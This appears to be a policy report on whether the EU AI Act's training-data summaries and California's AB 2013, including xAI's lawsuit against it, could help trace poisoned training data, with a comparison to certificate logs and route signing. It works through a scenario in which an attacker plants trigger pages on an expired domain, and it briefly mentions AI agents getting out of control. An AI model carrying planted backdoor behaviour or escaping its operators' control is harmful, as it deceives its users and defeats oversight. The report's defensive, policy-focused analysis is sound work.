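The template's first part identifies the provider and the model, including any earlier model that the provider modified. It also covers the languages in the data, the date of the most recent data and the approximate amount. For text, the provider ticks one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that these ranges often group very different models together. The policy group Open Future had proposed a template with exact figures, and it complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission watered down much of the detail.

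The second part covers the sources of the data. How much a provider must disclose depends on the kind of source.

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with links, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
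| The provider's own crawling | Crawler names and behaviour, months covered, kinds of site, largest domains |
| Data from users | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | Which models wrote it |
| Anything else | A description |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its type, such as text, that the provider used. If a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text datasets, the threshold would be:

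0.03 × 10 trillion = 300 billion tokens

Wikipedia could easily fall below that, as its tiny share of Dolma 3 suggests, so a developer could train on a poisoned Wikipedia dump without having to name Wikipedia.

A provider that crawls the web itself must list the top 10 percent of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that crawled 10 million domains would name 1 million of them, while a small company that crawled as many would name 1,000. The rule's scope confused developers, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

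Two details limit the list's value against poisoning. It gives domains only in the form "example.com", so a blog on a subdomain of a large platform would appear under the platform's name. It also leaves out pages the developer obtained through Common Crawl, because the template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset.

In the third part of the summary, the provider describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. Poisoned text is usually legal, so a provider can complete this part without describing any search for it. The provider can add other information about data processing in an optional field at the end.

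The template requires so little detail partly because, under the Act, the Commission must protect trade secrets and a summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed. Providers don't have to reveal the exact mix of their data or the individual works in it. If a domain is too small for the list, the Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped it, but providers can refuse.

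A provider must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market. If it continues training the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish, and their summaries may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve.

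### Where the AI Act does address poisoning

Article 15 of the Act mentions data poisoning by name, but it applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Where appropriate, these systems must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. One duty in the same chapter as Article 15 requires some users of these systems to assess the effects on people's rights. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives its start date as 2 December 2027. Article 15 probably starts on the same date for the same kinds of system.

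Article 15 puts the duty on whoever provides the finished system. A company that builds a hiring tool on one of OpenAI's models would have to consider poisoning in training data it has never seen. It could do little beyond asking OpenAI for assurances and testing the tool for strange behaviour.

Article 53 also requires model developers to keep technical documentation on where their training data came from and how they cleaned it and checked for unsuitable sources. The AI Office can request this documentation. It is closer to a provenance record than the public summary is, but a general account of each source would be enough to comply. Most open models are exempt from this requirement.

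Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance. Its security measures mainly aim to prevent model theft, and they treat training-data tampering as an insider threat, so they do little about web pages poisoned before a crawler collects them.

### From four summaries to eighty

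The duty to publish summaries applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for another year. Many companies used the delay to put off complying. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* said that major providers were releasing new models without meeting even the weakened standard.

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for every available summary and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss project behind Apertus, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-generation company Bria AI. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, though Microsoft had not labelled it as the required summary. They found nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

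The researchers then scored the five documents on 242 measures, such as whether the provider had given its contact details. A document could earn full, half or no marks on each measure, and the more important measures counted for more. The transparency grade covered four qualities, including completeness and correctness. The usefulness grade reflected how easily people could find and understand the information.

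| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4 | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Phi-4's document left out whole sections. Where the template asks about public data, it stated that Microsoft follows the law on personal information.

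The grades measure how well a provider answered the template's questions, so a high grade doesn't mean anyone could trace a poisoned file. Bria AI, for example, got an A for usefulness although it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. The researchers also treated optional fields as compulsory, so a summary could lose marks without breaking the law. Even so, small organisations with far less money than OpenAI or Google produced good summaries.

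OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summaries in March, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026). Several large companies then published theirs just before enforcement began. Google's summary for its Gemini 3 Pro models is dated 2 July 2026, about eight months after the first of them went on sale. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July.

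Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three researchers work, has continued the count. Enforcement began on 2 August, and five days later the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries and graded 38 of them. Most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled, and most of those that used Common Crawl didn't say which of its crawls they had used.

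The lab also had trouble finding the documents. OpenAI, for example, links to its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act instead of putting them with each model's documentation.

By early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, of which the lab had graded 64. Apertus still had an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a C+ and a D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a C+ and a C. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance had since published summaries too.

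The lab also listed 46 models without a summary, up from 20 in August. Companies kept releasing models and the lab kept looking, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean compliance got worse. The figure also depends on what counts as a separate model. For example, the lab lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as missing a summary, but Google's document for Gemini 3 Pro lists Flash-Lite among the models it covers.

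### Information requests and possible fines

A provider that fails to publish an adequate summary risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission. The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. The AI Office can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

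The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 companies, including some that had published no summary, how they comply with EU copyright rules. It also asked some leading developers about security, particularly how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

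The Commission has since taken a harder tone, though mostly about problems other than the summaries. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a spokesman, asked about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had got out of control, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also describes the first real test of enforcement as concerning incidents rather than summaries. Uuk reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about the incidents.

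The AI Accountability Lab says the Office is still investigating the summaries, but apparently no company has yet been fined over one. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Under a draft procedure, each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### Tracing a poisoned domain

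Suppose an attacker buys an expired domain and, from 11 to 24 April 2026, serves pages that contain a trigger. A researcher discovers this in December and wants to know which models trained on those pages. The table applies OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) to this case. OpenAI put that model on the EU market on 3 September 2026.

| Field | OpenAI's entry | What the researcher learns |
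|---|---|---|
| Latest data | Some collected as late as 6 August 2026 | The pages appeared early enough to be included |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | OpenAI may have used the April 2026 crawl |
| Private datasets | Data from unnamed third parties | A supplier may have copied the pages |
| Crawler | GPTBot | Which visitor to look for in the site's logs |
| Crawl period | About March 2013 to May 2026 | The attack falls within it |
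| Main domains | Kinds of site, such as research repositories | Nothing about this domain |
| Synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | Some other models to check |
| Removal of illegal content | May include keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers | Nothing about legal but poisoned text |

The researcher can check Common Crawl's public index to see whether its April crawl, which began on the 10th, saved pages from the domain during the attack. If it did, the researcher would still need to know whether OpenAI used that crawl. OpenAI's entry lists only "Common Crawl", which covers well over a decade of archives.

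GPTBot's crawl has no public index. The server's logs would show whether GPTBot had visited, but the attacker controls the server. The crawl dates are also hard to interpret. They begin more than two years before OpenAI existed, so they must cover more than GPTBot's own visits.

OpenAI's entry for the main domains describes kinds of site but doesn't name any. A list of names would help only if the attacker's domain were among the top 10 percent by content. A site that generates endless pages might be, but a small one with 250 poisoned documents probably wouldn't. The list also wouldn't include dates, so the researcher would learn only that OpenAI had used something from the domain at some point since 2013, perhaps long before the attacker bought it.

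The entry on synthetic data is more useful because it would show that GPT-6 Astra had trained on GPT-5.5's output. If the researcher later found that GPT-5.5 had learned the planted behaviour, OpenAI would have a clear reason to test GPT-6 Astra for it, though the behaviour might not have passed between the models.

The other two companies' documents are no better for this purpose. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names Common Crawl but not the version, and gives the crawl period as March 2024 to July 2026. For domains, it describes several kinds of site and mentions ".com, .org, and .net". The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) scores the summary's section on crawled data at 24.1 percent for usefulness.

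Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) doesn't name any public dataset or domain. Google gives Gemini 3 Pro's "knowledge cut-off", January 2025, in the template's field for when it collected its crawled data. The researcher can rule out the original Gemini 3 Pro, because Google released it five months before the attack. But the summary also covers later models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, and doesn't give collection dates for any newer data used to train them.

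The researcher therefore can't establish from any of the three summaries that a model trained on the poisoned pages. The researcher can do little more with them than rule out some older models by date. For Apertus, the researcher could rebuild the dataset from the published scripts and search it.

Even a website's owner can struggle to prove that a developer trained on its content. In a case against Google over a Hungarian publisher's articles, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) found nothing to support the assumption that the articles had helped train Gemini. The opinion is advice to the EU's Court of Justice, which doesn't have to follow it. The publisher knew which articles it was asking about, but someone investigating poison may have only fragments of the original pages.

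### What would have to be added

**Snapshot identifiers.** The simplest improvement would be for developers to name the exact version of each public dataset they used. They would list the crawls they used from Common Crawl and give the commit hash for a dataset on Hugging Face. In the example, the researcher could then rule out Common Crawl as the direct source for every model whose developer had skipped the April crawl. If a developer had used that crawl, the researcher still couldn't be sure that the model was trained on the pages, because the developer's filters might have removed them.

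Developers could object that a list of crawls would show competitors part of how they train their models and give publishers evidence for lawsuits. An attacker might also learn which crawls a company prefers. These risks seem small for data that anyone can download, and the template already includes a field for a link to each large dataset. The Commission could probably add a field for versions when it next reviews the template. To cover Wikipedia, it would also need to lower the 3 percent threshold or make an exception for widely used sources.

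**Public hashes.** A developer could publish a hash of every document it trained on. For a model with 100 billion documents, SHA-256 hashes would take up:

100 billion × 32 bytes = 3.2 terabytes

The researcher could hash a saved copy of a poisoned page and look for a match. But anyone else could do the same with any other page, which would let competitors and copyright holders reconstruct much of the dataset. Developers would strongly resist this, and the Act's protection of trade secrets would support their position.

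The search would also miss many pages. Two developers who extract the text of the same page with different software may get slightly different results, and therefore different hashes. Text rewritten by a language model wouldn't match either.

Providers could instead keep confidential records of each document's address, collection date and hash, and search them when the AI Office asks. In the example, the Office would send every provider the domain and the dates of the attack, and each would list any of its models trained on those pages. The Office could then tell the affected providers to test those models, and warn companies that had built products on them.

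Companies could keep these records on their own systems, so the Office wouldn't hold a huge store of trade secrets that someone could steal. Storing the records is cheap, but reconstructing them for older models could be impossible. Small developers would need simpler rules or free software.

Lawsuits are a bigger obstacle. A precise list of everything a model trained on would be very useful to a publisher suing the model's developer, and courts might order the developer to hand it over. A company that expects to be sued has a reason to keep vague records unless the law requires better ones. Legislators could limit the use of these records to security purposes, but publishers would reasonably object to a law that hid evidence of copyright infringement.

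The Office would also have trouble checking the answers. According to Uuk, several civil society groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. To check answers about poisoning, the Office could run its own websites, record which pages each crawler collected, and later ask the developers about those pages. A developer might have discarded the pages before training, but it should still have a record of collecting them.

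Such records go well beyond a "summary", so a new template would probably not be enough to require them. The Commission could try to add them to the technical documentation that developers must already prepare, since the Act lets it update the required contents as technology changes. Companies might challenge that in court as too large a change, and if they won, the EU would have to amend the Act.

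**Records of filtering.** A list of sources also doesn't show what a developer did with them. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) criticizes both the EU and California laws because summaries of a dataset's contents leave critical processes hidden. For poisoning, the missing information would include which filters a developer ran and whether it had tested them on known examples of poisoned data. Publishing this information could help attackers, so developers might share those details only with the Office.

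In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) compare data transparency policies to nutrition labels and argue that they take too little account of research on which disclosures work. For example, a list of a million domains could satisfy the EU template but be of little use to most people. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend more structured questions and a single website for all the summaries. With those changes and a field for snapshots, a researcher could use one search to find every model trained on a particular crawl.

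### The AI Office's reach and priorities

The AI Office can reach more models with one rule than any other actor considered so far. It can bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as developers of open models and Chinese companies, if they put their models on the EU market. Based on the 80 published summaries and 46 missing ones, the rule already appears to cover well over a hundred models, though some summaries cover several.

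The European Commission can demand information from model developers, order corrections and impose fines, but Article 53 doesn't let it order Common Crawl to publish a signed manifest or Hugging Face to pin downloads. It could still influence both indirectly by requiring developers to report the exact version of every dataset they use, because developers would then want hosts and crawl operators to make versions easy to identify and check.

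The Office currently knows little about what any model trained on, and the Commission has said that it won't check whether a developer used a particular work. That policy is sensible for copyright, because millions of authors might ask. Reports of poisoned domains would probably be much rarer, so the Office could investigate each one. Mätzler notes that the Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other people's models, and people could use any of these to report poisoning.

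The Office has good reasons to pursue copyright first. The summaries exist largely because rights holders wanted them, and rights holders can complain when a company leaves one blank. The incidents involving AI agents are also more urgent than poisoning, which so far has occurred mostly in laboratories. A company and its customers may not know that it trained on a poisoned page, so the Office is unlikely to receive many complaints that would lead it to give poisoning a higher priority.

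## California's training-data transparency law

Since 1 January 2026, California has also required developers to publish a summary of their training data. The law, AB 2013, doesn't mention poisoning. It matters for poisoning mainly because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is suing to block it, and some of xAI's arguments would apply to almost any rule that made developers reveal where their data came from.

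### Twelve topics and no penalty

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) covers anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use. The developer must post documentation on its website before offering the system to Californians, even if the system is free. This requirement covers systems released since 1 January 2022 and applies again whenever an update materially changes a system's functions or performance.

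The documentation must contain a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve topics. Developers must give the data's sources or owners, its purpose, the number of data points (which can be a range), and their types. They must disclose whether the data includes copyrighted or similarly protected material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information, and whether they bought or licensed it. They must also disclose whether and why they cleaned or modified the data, the period of collection, the date of first use, and whether they used synthetic data.

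The law exempts systems that serve only to ensure security and integrity, systems that serve only to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal entity. It has no exemption for small companies or open models, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The law sets no penalty and doesn't assign any agency to enforce it. According to Popular AI, a legislative committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law on business practices, as the likely means of enforcement, and the state's Justice Department asked for money from that law's fund to monitor compliance. The state apparently hasn't enforced the transparency law against anyone yet. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, the lack of guidance on enforcement gives companies more reason to disclose as little as possible.

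### What the companies published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documentation by 1 January, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles. xAI included a short disclosure in a safety framework dated 30 December 2025. Popular AI reports that the disclosure lists only broad categories of data, such as public internet data and third-party material.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes Anthropic's document as more structured and expects other developers to model theirs on these two. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* quotes much of Anthropic's document. The table compares the two companies' answers on the topics most relevant to tracing data.

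| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, unnamed partners, users, human trainers | The web and unnamed suppliers |
| Bought or licensed | Some data comes through partnerships | Some comes through commercial arrangements |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio, audiovisual | Text, images, human preferences, safety and adversarial data |
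| Protected material | May include it | May include it |
| Personal and consumer information | May include both | May include both |
| Cleaning | Unspecified techniques to improve performance and accuracy | No specific steps |
| Collection period | About 2018 to the present | Varies by model, with a reference to system cards |
| First use | 2021 | No date |

OpenAI also confirms that it uses synthetic data. It doesn't name the models that generated the data, although it does name them in its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra.

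Johnston doubts that Anthropic's answers meet even the minimum the law requires. Johnston estimates that Anthropic's figure of "billions of tokens" is probably too low by a factor of at least 10,000, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Anthropic refers readers to its system cards for collection dates, but Johnston found none in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then its newest public model. Anthropic's disclosure also doesn't mention the printed books that the company bought and scanned, unless Anthropic counts them as data from suppliers. Johnston still thinks it may be the best of the disclosures.

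### What a security investigator could learn

Suppose a company that sells code as AI training data discovers that someone altered its files in June 2025, and an investigator wants to know which models were trained on the altered files.

On a strict reading, AB 2013 could help more than the EU template does. The template lets developers describe a private dataset in general terms if its name isn't publicly known, whereas AB 2013 requires them to disclose "the sources or owners of the datasets" and makes no exception for private ones. If developers named their suppliers, the investigator would know whom to contact. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so OpenAI and Anthropic describe their suppliers as a group without naming any.

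**Collection dates.** A developer that obtained the code in March 2025 and never updated it would have a copy from before the tampering, so separate dates for each dataset could show that some models were not trained on the tampered code. OpenAI gives one period for all its data, from about 2018 to the present, which can't rule out any model. Its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives an earlier start date, about March 2013, for the crawl period. The two fields may cover different things, but neither document explains the difference.

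An investigator would want to know whether a developer had compared the files with the supplier's hashes or searched them for malicious code, but the law requires developers to disclose only whether they cleaned the data and for what purpose. OpenAI's disclosure suggests that it cleaned its data mainly to improve its models. This offers little reassurance, because quality filters can miss well-written poison. But it doesn't show that OpenAI neglects security, since the company could run such checks without describing them.

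The investigator would have to ask each developer directly, and AB 2013 doesn't oblige any of them to reply.

### xAI's case against the law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It set out its arguments in January in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

xAI's main concern is that competitors will copy its choice of data. It gives the example of developers looking for legal texts. Most will think of the courts' own websites, but some may also use less obvious sources, such as the legal website Justia. A rival that learns about the extra source can get the same data without having to discover its value. xAI also argues that disclosing the size of its datasets would show rivals what they lack, and that disclosing its cleaning methods would show which data it considers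 most useful.

Under California law, information is a trade secret if its owner has tried to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. xAI says it protects its dataset information with confidentiality agreements and limits on which employees can see the data and for how long. The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property in this sense. A landowner who has to obey a new regulation still has the land, but a secret permanently loses its value once it is published, and California offers the owner nothing in return.

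xAI adds that it began investing in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and expected the law to protect its secrets. That point is weaker for newer models such as Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, ten months after the governor signed AB 2013.

The company also argues that California is forcing it to speak. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, including about facts. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against a state law that required social media companies to report how they moderate content. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a law that fits it closely. xAI wants the same standard applied to AB 2013, but argues that the law would fail an easier one too. It says customers care how well a model works and can learn more about that from test results than from a list of datasets,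 while competitors have the expertise to use such a list.

Finally, xAI calls the law too vague to obey. The law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and a developer can't tell whether its summary should run to "100 words or 100 pages". A company worried about enforcement might therefore reveal more than the law requires, and it couldn't take the information back.

### The judge's answer

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

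Judge Bernal found xAI's trade-secret claims too general. A company must describe its secrets precisely enough to separate them from what everyone in the field already knows, as PPC Land explains in its account of the order. Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

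The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the rest. Bernal thought the summaries were likely commercial speech because they give potential customers information about a product. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary. He found it hard to believe that no customer could use the information. Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for instance, might want to know whether it was trained on medical data.

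He also thought the list of twelve topics made the law clear enough for now and noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

In the ruling, Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech grounds, since evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help customers or that the law requires more than it needs to. The disclosures published so far could be part of that evidence. If companies comply with a few vague paragraphs, xAI can argue that the law compels speech without informing anyone. Bernal also left open whether the law covers only training data or everything a company uses in development, and xAI could still base a claim on a specific trade secret.

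### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief in mid-May. California's response was due on 15 July and briefs from outside groups on 22 July, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law. The court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the main case until the appeal is over.

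The appeal is only about temporary relief, but the court's choice of test could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the judges apply strict scrutiny broadly, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. California and Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute both want a more lenient test than Bernal's. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should review laws less strictly when they give people accurate information about commercial products.

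In November the same court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The court might likewise allow some training-data disclosure duties while blocking others, but the decision is only a loose guide because climate reports raise different issues.

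### Descriptions, records and yes-or-no questions

California defends AB 2013 partly by arguing that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. California couldn't make those arguments about a law that required developers to publish the address, date and hash of every training document. A developer could then name a particular supplier or unusual source it would have to reveal, which is the kind of detail Bernal found missing.

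A more detailed law would have some advantages in court. Developers would know what they had to provide, so they would find it harder to call the law vague. The state could also justify it as protection against tampering, and show how the records would help find poisoned models. But a court might ask why the public needs to see those records when a security agency could use them privately.

Developers could answer some questions about data integrity while revealing very little. xAI objects to several of AB 2013's topics only if they require more than a "yes" or "no". A law could require developers to say whether they compare downloaded datasets with published hashes, record the source and collection date of each document, and test their filters on planted samples. A rival couldn't copy anyone's data from the answers. The investigator with the altered code still wouldn't know which models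 were trained on it, but would know which developers had the records to find out. xAI could object that even a one-word answer is compelled speech, but it would have a harder time arguing that the burden is excessive.

### Confidential reports to a regulator

xAI also complains that AB 2013 gives companies no way to mark an answer as confidential. A law that allowed confidential answers could let a regulator ask developers to search their records for the altered code, much as the EU's AI Office could ask about a poisoned domain. Competitors wouldn't see the answers, so the secrets would keep their value, and the claim that the state had taken property would be much weaker.

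However, confidentiality makes the free-speech question less predictable. Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny because the summaries inform customers, which a confidential report wouldn't do. California would need a different justification, probably security. The state would have a reasonable case, since governments routinely collect private information from companies, such as in tax returns, but AB 2013's success so far wouldn't settle the question.

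Outsiders would also be unable to check the answers. Johnston could find the gaps in Anthropic's disclosure only because it was public. A sensible arrangement would publish the yes-or-no answers and keep supplier and document details confidential. The regulator could also publish the number of models affected by each incident without identifying the data. It would need staff who could judge the quality of the records, and legal protection against public requests for them.

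### What California can and cannot do

AB 2013 probably covers most of the important models in the US, since few developers would want to keep a chatbot out of California. Unlike the EU's rule, it doesn't give developers of older models extra time. But it regulates only what developers publish. It covers Hugging Face as a developer of its own models, not as a host of other people's data, and it doesn't apply to Common Crawl's archive. It also doesn't give the state a right to see the records behind a summary, so officials learn little more from it than the public does.

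The bill's sponsor wanted to help people compare AI systems and deal with their shortcomings, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Poisoning could count as a shortcoming, but customers can't complain about poisoning they don't know about. xAI's lawsuit gives California another reason to be cautious. If the state ordered a developer to name its data suppliers now, it would undercut its argument that the law requires only general descriptions, and might give xAI the specific trade secret its case has lacked.

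## Web certificates and internet routing: two integrity systems that spread

The EU and California require developers to describe their training data, but neither stops anyone from training on data that lacks a hash or a record of its origin. Two older internet systems do block what fails a check. Browsers reject a certificate, the file that identifies a website, unless it comes with proof that it was entered in a public log. Many large networks reject traffic routes that conflict with a signed record. Both systems now cover most of the internet, so they offer some evidence of what gets an industry to adopt integrity checks.

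### How a certificate log works

A browser trusts a certificate because a company called a certificate authority has signed it. Browsers trust many authorities, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any website. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. *SoK* (2019), a survey of web certificates, reports that break-ins at authorities produced false certificates for well-known sites, including Google's. Anyone who has a false Google certificate and can intercept a connection can pose as Google without the browser showing anything unusual. Google had no public record it could check for certificates it hadn't ordered.

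Google's engineers responded by developing Certificate Transparency, which began in 2013. MDN's *Certificate Transparency* lists the DigiNotar breach and failings at two other authorities among the reasons for it.

According to the Certificate Transparency project's website, an authority sends a draft of a certificate to a log before issuing it. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is the operator's promise to add the certificate within a set time. The authority usually puts the timestamp in the finished certificate, and the browser looks for it when someone visits the site.

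The log keeps its entries in a Merkle tree. A program hashes every certificate, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash remains. If the operator changes or deletes an old entry, the final hash no longer fits the earlier ones, and anyone who saved those can tell. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the operator supplies about one hash for each level of the tree. Certificate Transparency counts about 2.56 billion logged certificates since 2013. If a single log held them all, the proof would need:

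log₂(2.56 billion) ≈ 31.3, or about 32 hashes

At 32 bytes each, that is about one kilobyte.

A log lets a website's owner find a false certificate and have it revoked. It doesn't prevent false certificates, and a browser will accept one that somebody has logged. By 2018 the logs had helped uncover many mistakes by certificate authorities, according to Böck's *Certificate Transparency logging is now mandatory*.

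The signed timestamp is only a promise, so someone also has to check that log operators keep it. Some Chrome users let their browsers send a random sample of certificates and timestamps to a monitor run by Google. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) gives the chance of catching an attack this way as:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that a browser reports a given certificate, and n is the number of false certificates that reach participating browsers. If p were 1 in 1,000, an attack using 1,000 false certificates would have a 63 percent chance of being detected, but one aimed at a single person would almost certainly go undetected.

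### Chrome's deadline

For several years, certificate authorities had to log only "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. Google then decided that Chrome would require logging for every new public certificate. It planned to start in October 2017 but gave the industry another six months. According to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, the rule applies to certificates issued after 30 April 2018.

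A website that breaks the rule faces immediate consequences. *Certificate Transparency and HTTPS* (Seifried, 2018) quotes Google's warning that visitors would see a full-page notice and that parts of other pages would fail to load. Chrome began enforcing the rule in version 68, due in late July 2018, according to *Certificate Transparency Compliance Monitoring* (Ristić, 2018).

Certificate authorities started logging certificates before the deadline. DigiCert, one of the largest, began logging all new public certificates on 1 February (Wilson, 2018, *DigiCert Certificates Will Be Publicly Logged Starting Feb. 1*). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made logging its default on 24 April and told customers that this would prevent error messages in Chrome.

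Adoption did not jump at once. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) found proof of logging in 32.6 percent of connections observed at a Californian university. The share barely moved after April, probably because the rule exempted existing certificates and the warnings hadn't started. The older certificates have since expired, so practically every public website now needs a logged certificate to reach Chrome users. The main exception is for organisations' internal sites.

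Chrome had two advantages that are rare among those who handle training data. Websites depended on its users, and it could check compliance mechanically by looking for a valid timestamp. Google also had a direct interest in the outcome, because attackers had impersonated its sites.

### Signing routes and rejecting false ones

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and these announcements are called routes. A network can announce addresses that belong to someone else, by mistake or to intercept traffic, and its neighbours may pass the false route on.

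Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of internet addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce it. In a separate step, other networks compare the routes they receive with these records and reject any that conflict. *RPKI in Latin America*, from ayuda.la, explains that a network protects its own addresses by signing, but has to turn on route checking to reject hijacks of other networks' addresses.

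Suppose a bank signs a record of its routes and a foreign network then announces the bank's addresses. The false route will still spread through every network that doesn't check the record. A network that checks and rejects it protects the bank, its own customers and any networks that get their routes from it. But if the bank made an error in the record, that network will reject the bank's real route, and its customers will complain to it. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, by the network monitoring company Kentik, reports that a faulty record cut off all of North Korea's small internet.

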